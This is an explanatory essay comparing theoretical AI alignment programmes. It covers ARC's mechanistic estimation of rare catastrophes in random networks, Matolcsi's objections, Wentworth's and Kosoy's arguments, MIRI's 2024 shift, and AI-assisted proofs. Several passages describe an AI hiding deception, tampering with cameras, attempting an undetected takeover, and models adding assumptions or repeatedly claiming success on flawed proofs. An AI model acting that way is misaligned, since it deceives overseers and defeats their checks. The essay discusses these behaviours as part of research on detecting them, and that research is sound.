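Knowing the structure of the model and detector can make it easier to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million, and that someone has worked out from the internals that the conditions are independent. A catastrophe then has probability 1 in 10¹⁸. Seeing one would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million.

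### The presumption of independence

In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed treating quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. They called this the presumption of independence. Suppose a network makes each of two errors with probability 0.1. The first estimate of the probability that it makes both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Someone then finds that both errors depend partly on the same neuron, which gives them a covariance of 0.005. Covariance is the amount by which the probability of both events exceeds the product of their separate probabilities, so the estimate rises to 0.015.

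Unlike a proof, which settles a question, a heuristic argument only revises an estimate, and later arguments may revise it again. Mathematicians use such arguments to estimate how many twin primes there are, meaning pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number N, roughly one number in every ln N is prime. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is prime, there would be about 6,250 pairs below a million. But if n is odd, so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate. Accounting for divisibility by 3 then lowers it by a quarter. The corrections for all the primes together multiply the first estimate by 1.32, giving about 8,250 pairs, compared with a true count of 8,169. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved.

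### Passing an estimate through a small network

A small example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero, a rule called ReLU. The inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The first hidden neuron has weights 1 and 0, the second has 0.6 and 0.8, and the output neuron has 1 and −1. Estimating the average output takes four steps.

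1. Before the ReLU, both hidden totals have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is 0.6, because both use the first input.
2. After the ReLU, standard formulas for the normal distribution give each neuron a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, with a covariance of 0.180.
3. The output neuron subtracts the second value from the first. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322.
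4. If the difference were normal, its average after the ReLU would be 0.399 times its standard deviation, or 0.227.

Presuming independence at step 3 would have left out the covariance and given 0.329, while the exact answer is 0.178. Most of the error that remains with the covariance included arises at step 4, because both hidden neurons are zero for 35 per cent of inputs. The difference is then exactly zero, which a normal distribution does not allow for.

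Cumulants describe such departures from the normal distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. All higher ones are zero for a normal distribution. In this example, the difference is symmetric about zero, so its third-order cumulant is zero, but its fourth-order cumulant is not.

| What the estimate includes | Estimated average output |
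|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.329 |
| Covariance as well | 0.227 |
| Fourth-order cumulant as well | 0.206 |
| Exact answer | 0.178 |

Sampling about 165 random inputs would typically give an estimate as close as 0.206, so there is no gain in a network this small. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron sums the outputs of hundreds of others, and such sums are much closer to a normal distribution.

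### Whether there is always an explanation

The method can succeed only if there is an explanation of the network to find. ARC's no-coincidence principle holds that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, calls this principle the cornerstone of the agenda. He recalls that the team could nearly always find such an explanation for the famous theorems and conjectures it examined, but he still finds the principle dubious, though somewhat plausible.

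Neyman published a precise version in 2025, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into strings of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If a circuit scrambled its inputs randomly, about 1 in 1,024 of these, or about 1,024 in total, would have outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance of no such case would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

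According to the conjecture, some efficient checking program accepts every circuit with no such case when given a suitable, reasonably short piece of advice, while for 99 per cent of random circuits no advice makes it accept. The advice does not have to be a proof, because the program may wrongly accept a few circuits. If it had to be right about every circuit, the advice would amount to a short proof, and most complexity theorists doubt that claims of this kind always have one.

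John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson (2025) asked whether neural networks could replace the circuits in the conjecture. To do so, a network with random weights must give nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs. They proved that very wide networks do this exactly when the activation function, which each neuron applies to the sum of its weighted inputs, is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed sums. ReLU fails because it is never negative, so its average is above zero. Two unrelated inputs produce activity with a similarity of 0.32 after one wide ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, where 1 means the same pattern. Subtracting ReLU's average, 0.399, from each neuron's output fixes this. The result gives researchers a new setting in which to study the conjecture, but it is not evidence that the conjecture is true.

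### At least as accurate as sampling

Neyman's article describes ARC's current target, the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network has an explanation, about as long as its list of weights, that allows an estimator to do as well as sampling. Sampling with N random inputs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N, and the estimator has to match that error in roughly the time that N runs of the network would take.

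The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it has to deduce its answer from the network's structure. Suppose a crude argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs that the estimator tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, because it cannot deduce from those 100 results how the network behaves on the other inputs. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator needs that explanation before it can answer 1.

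Neyman argues that such a cautious method can still keep up with sampling. In his example, by a naive argument, a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time, but it does so 49 per cent of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. If the gap is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must cause it. If, for example, only the first ten bits matter, the explanation has to include this fact, and the estimator can then try all 1,024 settings of those bits.

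The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. Another version requires a program to build the explanation during training, using compute in proportion to what the training uses. If the two use the same amount, the total doubles, which Neyman considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

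Arb Research's entry on *Heuristic explanations* describes the goal as predictions "certifiably at least as accurate" as sampling. Arb expects the methods to be human-readable and to have worst-case guarantees, but ARC's own target includes neither requirement. Neyman says an explanation may be as incomprehensible as the network, and the error bound is an average over random questions.

The target also gives a reason to begin with untrained networks. According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), an estimator with no explanation of a trained network should treat the network's weights as random, and so give a high estimate of its loss. Explanations of the structure learned in training should then lower that estimate.

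### Results on random networks

ARC first tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in small, one- to four-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models. Jacob Hilton described the results in a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*. Methods that extrapolated from a network's internal activity beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better still. This method samples more often from inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for the resulting bias. The team then moved to simpler networks with random weights.

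The main result came in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper develops cumulant propagation, the method in the worked example, for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks like the one above. For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n² divided by the squared error. The paper proves that its best algorithm takes time proportional to n divided by the squared error, if the error is small enough and the activation functions are polynomials. At width 256, that makes it 256 times faster, ignoring constant factors, which get worse with depth.

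The proof does not cover ReLU, so they tested it. They used widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, with five random networks for each setting, and got the reference answers by running about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256, with equal numbers of arithmetic operations, the results were:

| Hidden layers | Best algorithms compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
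| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once they track fourth-order cumulants |

The theory had shown that the covariance between two different neurons shrinks as a network gets wider, but the variance of a single neuron does not. A rough approximation of the variances therefore makes the answer inaccurate at any width. Wu and colleagues handle the variances separately, which accounts for part of the gain. When they removed this and a related correction, the error stopped falling with width.

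To study rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 only when a neuron's total input exceeds 3. They tested 205 random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, and limited sampling to 5,695 inputs. Sampling was worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's error was under 30 per cent for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative for probabilities down to almost 1 in 57 million.

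The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The savings over sampling are in arithmetic operations, and *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (ARC, 2026) acknowledges that ARC's unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling.

ARC compares explaining a random network to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that keeps only the low-order ones would miss them. In comments on his post *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who returned as executive director this year, said that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks.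 His test cases are the AlgZoo models, tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks, one of which has 432 weights.

### An open contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and invited anyone to improve on them. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its neurons' average outputs within a fixed computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd, the company running the contest with ARC, will rank the final entries on networks that no contestant has seen.

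The warm-up networks were 256 neurons wide and 8 layers deep, and the first phase raised the depth to 32. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) gives the current size as 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and the closing date for entries as 17 October 2026.

One first-phase entry shows that a good score does not require an explanation. Nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, ran every network on the same fixed set of inputs, spaced so that their average is exact for simple polynomials. On the 50 public networks, the squared error was 2.416 × 10⁻⁷, a 2.7-fold reduction from the sampling reference's 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. Nygaard's headline figure of 4.2 also includes a bonus for unused computing budget.

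ARC wants more than low error, so it offers a second prize for the method that most improves its understanding. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC will award this prize at its own discretion and is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling.

### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

Matolcsi left ARC very sceptical of its wider plan. He worries most that some of a network's behaviour cannot be explained by looking only inside the network. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and an explanation of the weights cannot include the history that produced the data. ARC therefore has to accept some regularities without explaining them. But if "the model behaves nicely when asked to" could be one of them, the explanation would fail to reveal a model that behaves nicely only to avoid suspicion.

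When Matolcsi was at ARC, it hoped that a well-chosen measure of explanation quality would direct a limited computing budget to what mattered. He doubted that anyone could design one. For example, if a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two, a search for better explanations might use its whole budget deriving Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model that hides deception. ARC also considered explaining only why a catastrophe detector rarely fires, but he saw no method for tracing the detector's output back to the relevant parts of the model.

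Explanations that mention goals pose another problem. People explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that competent staff have the job of putting it there. If an AI guards a diamond, a similar explanation of why the cameras show a diamond would be that the AI competently aims to make them show one. That explanation fits equally well whether the AI has protected the diamond or has stolen it and tampered with the cameras.

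A researcher at ARC replied in 2025 that the best case for the work rested on a more modest goal, a formal framework that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. Matolcsi answered that even this would have to deal with brute facts from the data. After consulting others, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right" about any realistic use in alignment.

In 2026 a commenter who had just returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, gave bolder answers. ARC had once been willing to accept some facts about computation without explanation, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and accepts unexplained facts only about data from outside the system. ARC should therefore be able to predict how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chances of winning more accurately than it could by playing out games.

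This account also removes the problem of choosing what to explain, because a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, covers all the structure that training has built. The estimator works out the remaining detail, and gets more of it right the longer it runs. ARC would prefer any brute facts about data to be simple, like "Obama follows Barack", rather than "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model.

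Matolcsi thanked the commenter but no longer felt close enough to the work to respond. The new position is easier to refute, since a single trained network that could not be explained would count against it. But it makes the first stage harder, and ARC cannot test the answer about data until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

### What a number allows outsiders to check

Matolcsi never described the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. In a LessWrong shortform post, he concluded that either ARC's direction is fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstood the basics after more than a year. The random-network results, including the failure at eight layers, are easier to check. Anyone can download the code, generate a network, run it billions of times and see which estimate is closer.

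A general theory of agents has no such test. Mathematicians can check the proofs of Kosoy's regret bounds, but no measurement shows whether her laws describe the world well enough for the bounds to matter. Her dispute with Matolcsi over the hot stove was about what a sensible agent would do, and they had no reference answer to check against. Neyman says ARC was in a similar position before 2025 because it had no benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough.

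Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. He is fairly confident that neural networks have good explanations, but thinks there is less than a 50 per cent chance that finding them is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself. If ARC fails, he thinks there is a significant chance it will know within 6 to 12 months.

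The method's estimates can be checked only where somebody can obtain the true answer. Seventeen billion runs are enough to measure the probability of a 1-in-100-million event well, but a 1-in-10¹⁸ event would almost certainly never appear in them. ARC most wants to predict failures that rare, and for those, outsiders would have to rely on a theorem or on the method's record with more common events.

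Even with accurate estimates, researchers would also have to choose which events to estimate. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that alignment depends on what people want and on the circumstances, so it can't be determined from a model's weights. Christiano told another reader that an estimator would never report that a model is trying to take over. People could instead use it to estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and that probability should jump when a takeover attempt begins. He acknowledged that a model might take over in a way that no investigation would detect.

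## Why proponents continue and why others stopped

The arguments for continuing these programmes depend less on their results so far than on claims, mostly made by Wentworth and Kosoy, about what any successful approach to alignment will need. MIRI, which employed Garrabrant while he developed his two frameworks, concluded in January 2024 that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

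### Wentworth's bottleneck argument

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth looks for problems that block many different plans, because those problems will probably also block plans nobody has thought of yet. His example is an engineer in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier, the kind of device that became the transistor. The engineer cannot know which design will work, but almost any design will require quick prototypes in unusual materials and good ways to measure what happens inside them.

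Wentworth thinks abstraction is a problem of this kind for alignment. Researchers who want to read and edit a network's concepts have to decide which internal pieces, such as single neurons or components of the weight matrices, stand for concepts. The pieces they pick usually respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks they choose pieces that are easy to measure, although the network and its training data determine which ones are right. With a theory of abstraction, they would know what to look for.

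Researchers who want a general theory of agents meet the same problem. For example, they may want a test that finds anything in a physics simulation that copies itself, as a bacterium does. No copy matches the original atom for atom, so most of the work is defining what counts as a copy. Human wishes raise a similar difficulty. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. But "the tree" is a variable in that person's model of the world, and nobody has a general method for matching such variables to things outside the model. Wentworth extends the argument to moral philosophy because he estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of philosophy consists of precisely defining intuitive concepts.

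The definitions also have to work even when a powerful system optimises for them. Suppose a stated objective scores every plan within 1 point of its real value to people. The plan with the best stated score is then at most 2 points worse than the best plan available, because the objective can overrate the first by 1 point and underrate the second by 1 point. Errors that are small for every plan therefore do little harm, but problems arise when an objective works in ordinary cases and fails badly in unusual ones. In a well-known story, Soviet planners judged a factory by the number of nails it made and got huge numbers of useless tiny ones.

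Wentworth's example of a definition without such gaps is mutual information. Imagine a device that holds a secret number, equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and leaks a radio signal equal to the number's square. The signal has zero correlation with the secret, but an eavesdropper who receives 0 knows the secret is 0. A designer who checked only correlation would wrongly think the device safe. The mutual information is 0.92 bits, the average amount the signal reveals about the secret. If it were zero, no eavesdropper, however clever, could learn anything about the secret from the signal.

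All this shows that abstraction matters to many plans, but not that a theorem has to come before experiments. Wentworth's evidence that networks contain understandable structure includes the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's pictures of what individual neurons respond to, and Olah found that structure by examining networks directly. Wentworth answers that this approach goes wrong when researchers impose the wrong units, and that experiments mostly detect the mistake without correcting it. He also warns that inexperienced theorists usually make the same mistake through ad hoc mathematical definitions, and some critics of natural latents think he has done so too.

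Another objection starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of mind learn the same concepts. If so, networks already have roughly human concepts, and ordinary training might be enough to point them at what people want. Wentworth expects networks to have such concepts but gives ordinary training only about a 10 per cent chance of being enough. People who rate a model's answers make predictable errors, so a model trained on their ratings also learns to give answers that those errors favour. On this view, shared concepts help only someone who can find the right one inside the network and check it.

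### Whether engineering needs theory first

Many alignment researchers would rather rely on trial and error, as in ordinary engineering. Wentworth replies that engineers iterate well mainly where they already have solid theory, such as Newton's laws in mechanical engineering or the periodic table in chemical engineering. The theory lets them test parts separately and predict how the assembly will behave, so new bridges usually stand the first time. He argues that engineers in 1600 who wanted a mile-high tower as soon as possible would do better to study materials and structures than to build a series of ever taller towers.

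The history of beams supports him. Galileo's analysis of 1638 overestimated the strength of a beam by a factor of three, but he got the proportions right. Resistance to bending grows with the beam's width times the square of its depth. If a builder doubles every dimension of a beam that sticks out from a wall, it can hold four times the load at its free end, but it weighs eight times as much. A builder who kept scaling up would discover the limit when a beam broke under its own weight, while one who knew Galileo's rule could predict it from a test on a small beam, and the factor of three would cancel out.

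The history of steam engines is evidence against Wentworth's argument. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769, but Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of how much work an engine can get from heat until 1824. Language models are a more recent case of engineering that came before theory. Wentworth concedes that people are poor at getting software right the first time and says that AI looks like software in this respect, "but even more so".

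Steam engineers could learn this way because a weak engine or a burst boiler was obvious, and they could build another. Wentworth accepts that iteration solves most problems in technology, but concludes that the dangerous ones will be those it misses, because people don't notice them or get only one attempt. For example, raters who reward answers that look good may teach a model to hide its faults, and testers who missed a hidden fault ten times will probably miss it the next ten. So his case depends more on a prediction that alignment failures will be hard to see than on the history of engineering. Anyone who expects dangerous faults to appear first in weaker systems, where people can study them safely, has much less reason to wait for theory.

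### Kosoy's case for finishing the theory

Kosoy thinks nobody can have strong confidence in any method of alignment without a theory of agents. In an online exchange in 2025, a commenter suggested that a version of infra-Bayesianism able to compete with language models would probably be a change to fine-tuning that made the models generalise more cautiously. Kosoy answered that she doesn't usually see a safer language-model agent as a viable route to aligned AI. Her best guess is Physicalist Superimitation, but she wants the theory first so that people can judge which approaches are promising.

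The commenter doubted that anyone could complete a theory of agents, especially soon. Kosoy explained that she meant "complete" in the sense that information theory is complete, because it exists and engineers use it to build communication systems. As a less demanding comparison, she gave computational complexity, whose central conjectures remain unproved although researchers know what complexity is and can work it out for many problems. She added that "create" would have been a better word.

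Wentworth's work suggests a difficulty with Kosoy's plan. His list of bad ideas that theorists tend to start from includes a scheme that finds an agent in the world, infers its goal and then pursues that goal. He doesn't name Kosoy, but her protocol has the same outline. Wentworth once tested a very simple version by searching for a small probabilistic model inside equations that describe how the bacterium *E. coli* steers towards chemicals. The answer was extremely unstable because the definition left too much open. The test does not refute her plan, which has extra constraints, including a penalty for complicated goals and a requirement that the universe actually run the agent's program. It does suggest that the plan will depend heavily on those constraints.

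When the commenter raised practical versions of infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy declined to speculate in public because doing so "seems exfohazardous", meaning the information could do harm if it spread. The concern is reasonable if the theory is good, since a method that lets an agent learn in worlds it cannot fully describe could also make dangerous systems more capable. But her silence means outsiders cannot tell whether she has a practical method. The commenter replied that the conversation could not progress on those terms. Aryal and colleagues had to devise their own implementation for their 2026 experiments, and a poor result might be due to their choices rather than the theory.

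Secrecy may also slow the research. Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI until 2024, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets. His impression was that this slows it significantly, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. He still thinks some work should stay secret, roughly the kind that could advance dangerous capabilities, which is the category Kosoy has in mind.

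### Leaving the mathematics to machines

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth says that he and Lorell will mostly keep to foundations "until very late in the game", because people will still have to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. AI systems can now prove theorems that defeated human experts, so theorists could in principle stop and let machines do the work later, but Wentworth expects the quality of that work to depend mostly on how well people understand alignment themselves. He compares people who lack that understanding to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it can be done in principle. Giving the client a better expert would help less than improving the client's own understanding.

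AI mathematics advanced quickly in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February challenge that gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their models. An OpenAI model later refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* (2026), the outside mathematicians who checked the result were struck by the model's patience. Most experts had believed the conjecture, and even the few who looked for a counterexample would probably not have followed such a tedious approach. The mathematician Will Sawin has since improved on the model's construction.

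In July, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than half a century. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected when any one link is removed, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (2026) reports that OpenAI prompted the model not to give up. An AI system also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, told reporters that the counterexample mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials".

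These achievements weaken any argument that people must prove the theorems themselves. They are weaker evidence about people's role in choosing the questions, because mathematicians had precisely stated the best known of these problems decades before. The alignment programmes often have no such precisely stated problems. Kosoy, for example, has not found a condition that stops a learner from touching the hot stove without also requiring something impossible.

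In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes a similar gap in ordinary mathematics. He recalls a theorem of his own whose exact wording and proof came easily. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, report that AI tools can now write rigorous proofs from high-level sketches, which leaves the sketch to people. The refutation of Erdős's conjecture shows that models can go further when the question is clear.

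### A theorem that its author cannot yet explain

Lorell has already used AI provers on natural latents. He and Wentworth had claimed that wherever a weak natural latent exists, a strict one exists with a comparable error, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof. Lorell reports in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) that he spent about a month trying different ways of working with language models and Lean, and obtained a computer-checked proof.

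The theorem covers any two parts of the world that each have finitely many possible states. For any latent variable, some function of the two parts has a total strict error of at most C times the latent variable's total weak error, where C is the same in every case. The flawed proof had given C as 9, and the new one gave 1,771. Readers used AI models to reduce C to 698, then 517, 96 and finally below 7. One reader's computer calculation, not yet formalised in Lean, indicates that C must be above 2.

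Lorell did not write the proof out in prose, joking that it would be unsuitable "for even impolite human company", and he had not studied its internals closely. When a reader asked whether the lack of a simple proof meant that some intermediate theory was missing or that the conjecture was unnatural, Lorell said he had no idea. He hopes that a proof with a nearly exact constant will be more informative, since a proof of a loose bound may rely on steps that have little to do with the problem's structure.

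Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. One reader, who had seen AI systems add assumptions to make a task easier, had written a formal version of the conjecture without AI help before Lorell's post appeared, and confirmed that the proof covers it. Another had tried for about three weeks to get the same result from Claude Fable. The model reported success, then found and fixed flaws dozens of times. He gave up because he couldn't tell how much of the work was real.

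AI also helped readers test the question itself. One of them wanted a stronger theorem, in which the strict latent variable would have to explain at least as much of what the parts share as the weak one does, and only its redundancy error could grow. Another reader posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. It uses two copies of a coin toss that disagree 5 per cent of the time, and a latent variable that reveals the first copy one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. This latent variable has a redundancy error of 0.003 bits. A constant explains slightly less than it does, and any other function of the two tosses has a redundancy error of at least 0.286 bits, about 100 times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the latent variable reveals the copy more rarely. The first reader agreed that the stronger version was false and moved to a weaker one.

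Machines found a proof that people had failed to find, and a model helped to discard a bad conjecture, but people proposed both conjectures. The proof does not show whether natural latents are the right account of concepts, and one reader who worked on the bounds doubted that the theorem mattered much to the wider programme. Lorell says his approach is roughly what Resolution is doing, and he plans to make more use of it. Kosoy's group does not seem to have publicly reported working this way.

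### Why MIRI stopped

MIRI (2024) explained its decision in a January strategy update. Its leaders thought the alignment field was "very unlikely" to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, but politicians and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI's leaders expected. They therefore put policy and public communication ahead of research, and hoped governments would agree to halt progress towards AI systems smarter than people. They planned to continue some research but were more pessimistic that it would succeed unless policy gave it more time.

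MIRI had changed direction before, making agent foundations its focus in 2013 and turning to a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size in 2021 and 2022 but did not try to expand it. Lisa, a staff member, disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to the 2024 update. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted more of it to support safety standards.

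The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI said in its newsletter that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic about significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Senior staff had considered giving the team a new focus or letting it run independently under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided against both. Money was probably not the main reason, since MIRI (2024) reported in December that it had just over two years of reserves. It also said that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

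A commenter on the January update thought there was too little evidence for despair. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists similarly spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, until Einstein dropped it. Outsiders may also see no conceptual progress until a single work makes it clear to everyone, as happened with Newton and Darwin. These examples are all successes, so they do not show how often such work fails. Darwin also had the idea of natural selection about 20 years before he published *On the Origin of Species*, and MIRI's researchers doubted that they had 20 years.

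### Where the researchers went

Garrabrant and his colleagues left to work independently. One supporter spent weeks helping them look for a new legal home, and reported that they had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. Others replied that people following separate ideas might be better off without one. ALTER (2024), an Israeli organisation, wrote that its sister project ALTER-US had hired Appel and Gergely Szucs to work on Kosoy's agenda, while MIRI was moving away from mathematical work.

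Demski went without a salary for over a month and asked readers for donations. He studies "tiling", the question of when an agent that can modify itself, or build a successor, will preserve properties such as its own safety. This is hard because the agent has to trust something at least as intelligent as itself, whose behaviour it cannot predict in detail. By January 2026, according to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he had funding for 2025 and 2026 and was seeking money for 2027. His first paper after leaving treated self-modification as a special kind of action with known effects. In the next, any action could have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. The people he mentored in 2025 included Hanna Gabor, who has worked on infra-Bayesian haggling, and Paul Rapoport, who later mentored the first infra-Bayesian experiment. Demski now places most of his hope in Eisenstat's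 theory of condensation.

### How much comes down to timelines

In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled its researchers on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would arrive. Their median estimate was nine years, and the mean was 14.6, partly because one person said 52. Kosoy wrote in 2025 that the world more likely than not has over 15 years. MIRI's median implies a date around 2032 and Kosoy's estimate a date after 2040, though the two may not refer to quite the same event. A theory that took another 12 years would be in time only on Kosoy's estimate, so much of the disagreement between Kosoy and MIRI may be about dates.

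Timelines explain less of the disagreement between MIRI and Wentworth. He thinks they hardly affect what he should do unless they fall to about 18 to 24 months. He doesn't expect to solve alignment in two years, but he argues that partial progress on the main confusions helps other researchers by giving them a better idea of which questions to ask and which failures to look for. Kosoy is less hopeful about partial results. She thinks that in two years no method is likely to make much difference to the chance of catastrophe.

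MIRI's leaders also had doubts about funding today's theorists that a longer timeline would not remove. A reader of the June newsletter asked why an organisation that wanted a halt to AI development would not support research during the halt. A MIRI staff member replied that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though the staff member thought it good that the field existed. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not try to solve alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance human minds first and leave the problem to the enhanced people.

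| Proponent | View of the time available | What would make them stop or change course |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Matters little above about two years | With 18–24 months left, he would build something from the best understanding available |
| Kosoy | More likely than not over 15 years | No public statement known |
| Garrabrant | No public statement known | No public statement known |
| Christiano | About a 10% chance of success before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete | No fixed condition, but a significant chance of learning within 6–12 months if ARC is failing |

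Wentworth's deadline is hard to apply because he would have to rely on forecasts to know when he had reached it. He expects the final assembly to take less than 12 months, but chose a longer period to allow for delays and a few rounds of improvement. If powerful AI arrived two years sooner than he forecast, he would still be working on foundations.

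## How the programmes compare by the same measures of progress

The programmes can be compared by five outside measures, although each can miss something. Their proponents' own standards don't allow a comparison, because not all the proponents have said what would make them stop.

- **New theorems.** Someone in the programme has proved something that specialists in the relevant mathematics did not already have. But a theorem can be new because nobody needed it, and the measure gives no credit for good definitions, which take up much of the effort in all five programmes.
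- **Peer-reviewed publication.** Reviewers judge whether a result is correct and interesting in their own field, not whether it helps with alignment. The measure also misses proofs that a computer has checked, which are more certain to be correct than most reviewed ones.
- **Use by outsiders.** Someone outside the founding group has extended, tested or implemented the work. A theory that is hard to read does badly here whatever its merits.
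- **Application to a trained network or real data.** This misses theory about systems that nobody has built yet.
- **Effect on a decision.** A developer or government has built, delayed or released an AI system differently because of the work. This is closest to what the programmes are for, but it would come last, and companies do not always explain their decisions.

| Programme | New theorems | Peer review | Use by outsiders | Trained network or real data | Effect on a decision |
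|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesianism | Yes, regret bounds for credal sets | COLT 2025 | One team's toy agents | None found | None found |
| Natural abstractions | Yes, when two agents' latents must match | Preprint, review status unclear | Readers tightened a bound | Partial success on a digit network, failed image editor | None found |
| Cartesian frames | Yes, on observing and controlling events | Preprint, review status unclear | Kumar's computer-checked proofs | None found | None found |
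| Finite factored sets | Yes, the fundamental theorem | Submitted to a journal, outcome unclear | Mayer's extension to infinite sets | None found | None found |
| Heuristic explanations | Yes, faster than sampling on wide random networks | ICLR 2025 | Dunbar and Aaronson's paper, contest entries | Small transformers, where importance sampling did better | None found |

"None found" is weaker than proof that nothing exists, especially for decisions made inside companies.

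### New theorems and who proves them

All five programmes have new theorems, so this measure does little to distinguish them. The latest are in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), which studies how much computation a learner needs when its hypotheses are credal sets, a question Kosoy's earlier bounds did not address. The learner repeatedly picks a point in one ball as its action and sees a point in another ball as the outcome. Unknown linear equations relate the average outcome to the action but do not fully determine it, and the adversary, Murphy, chooses whatever they leave open.

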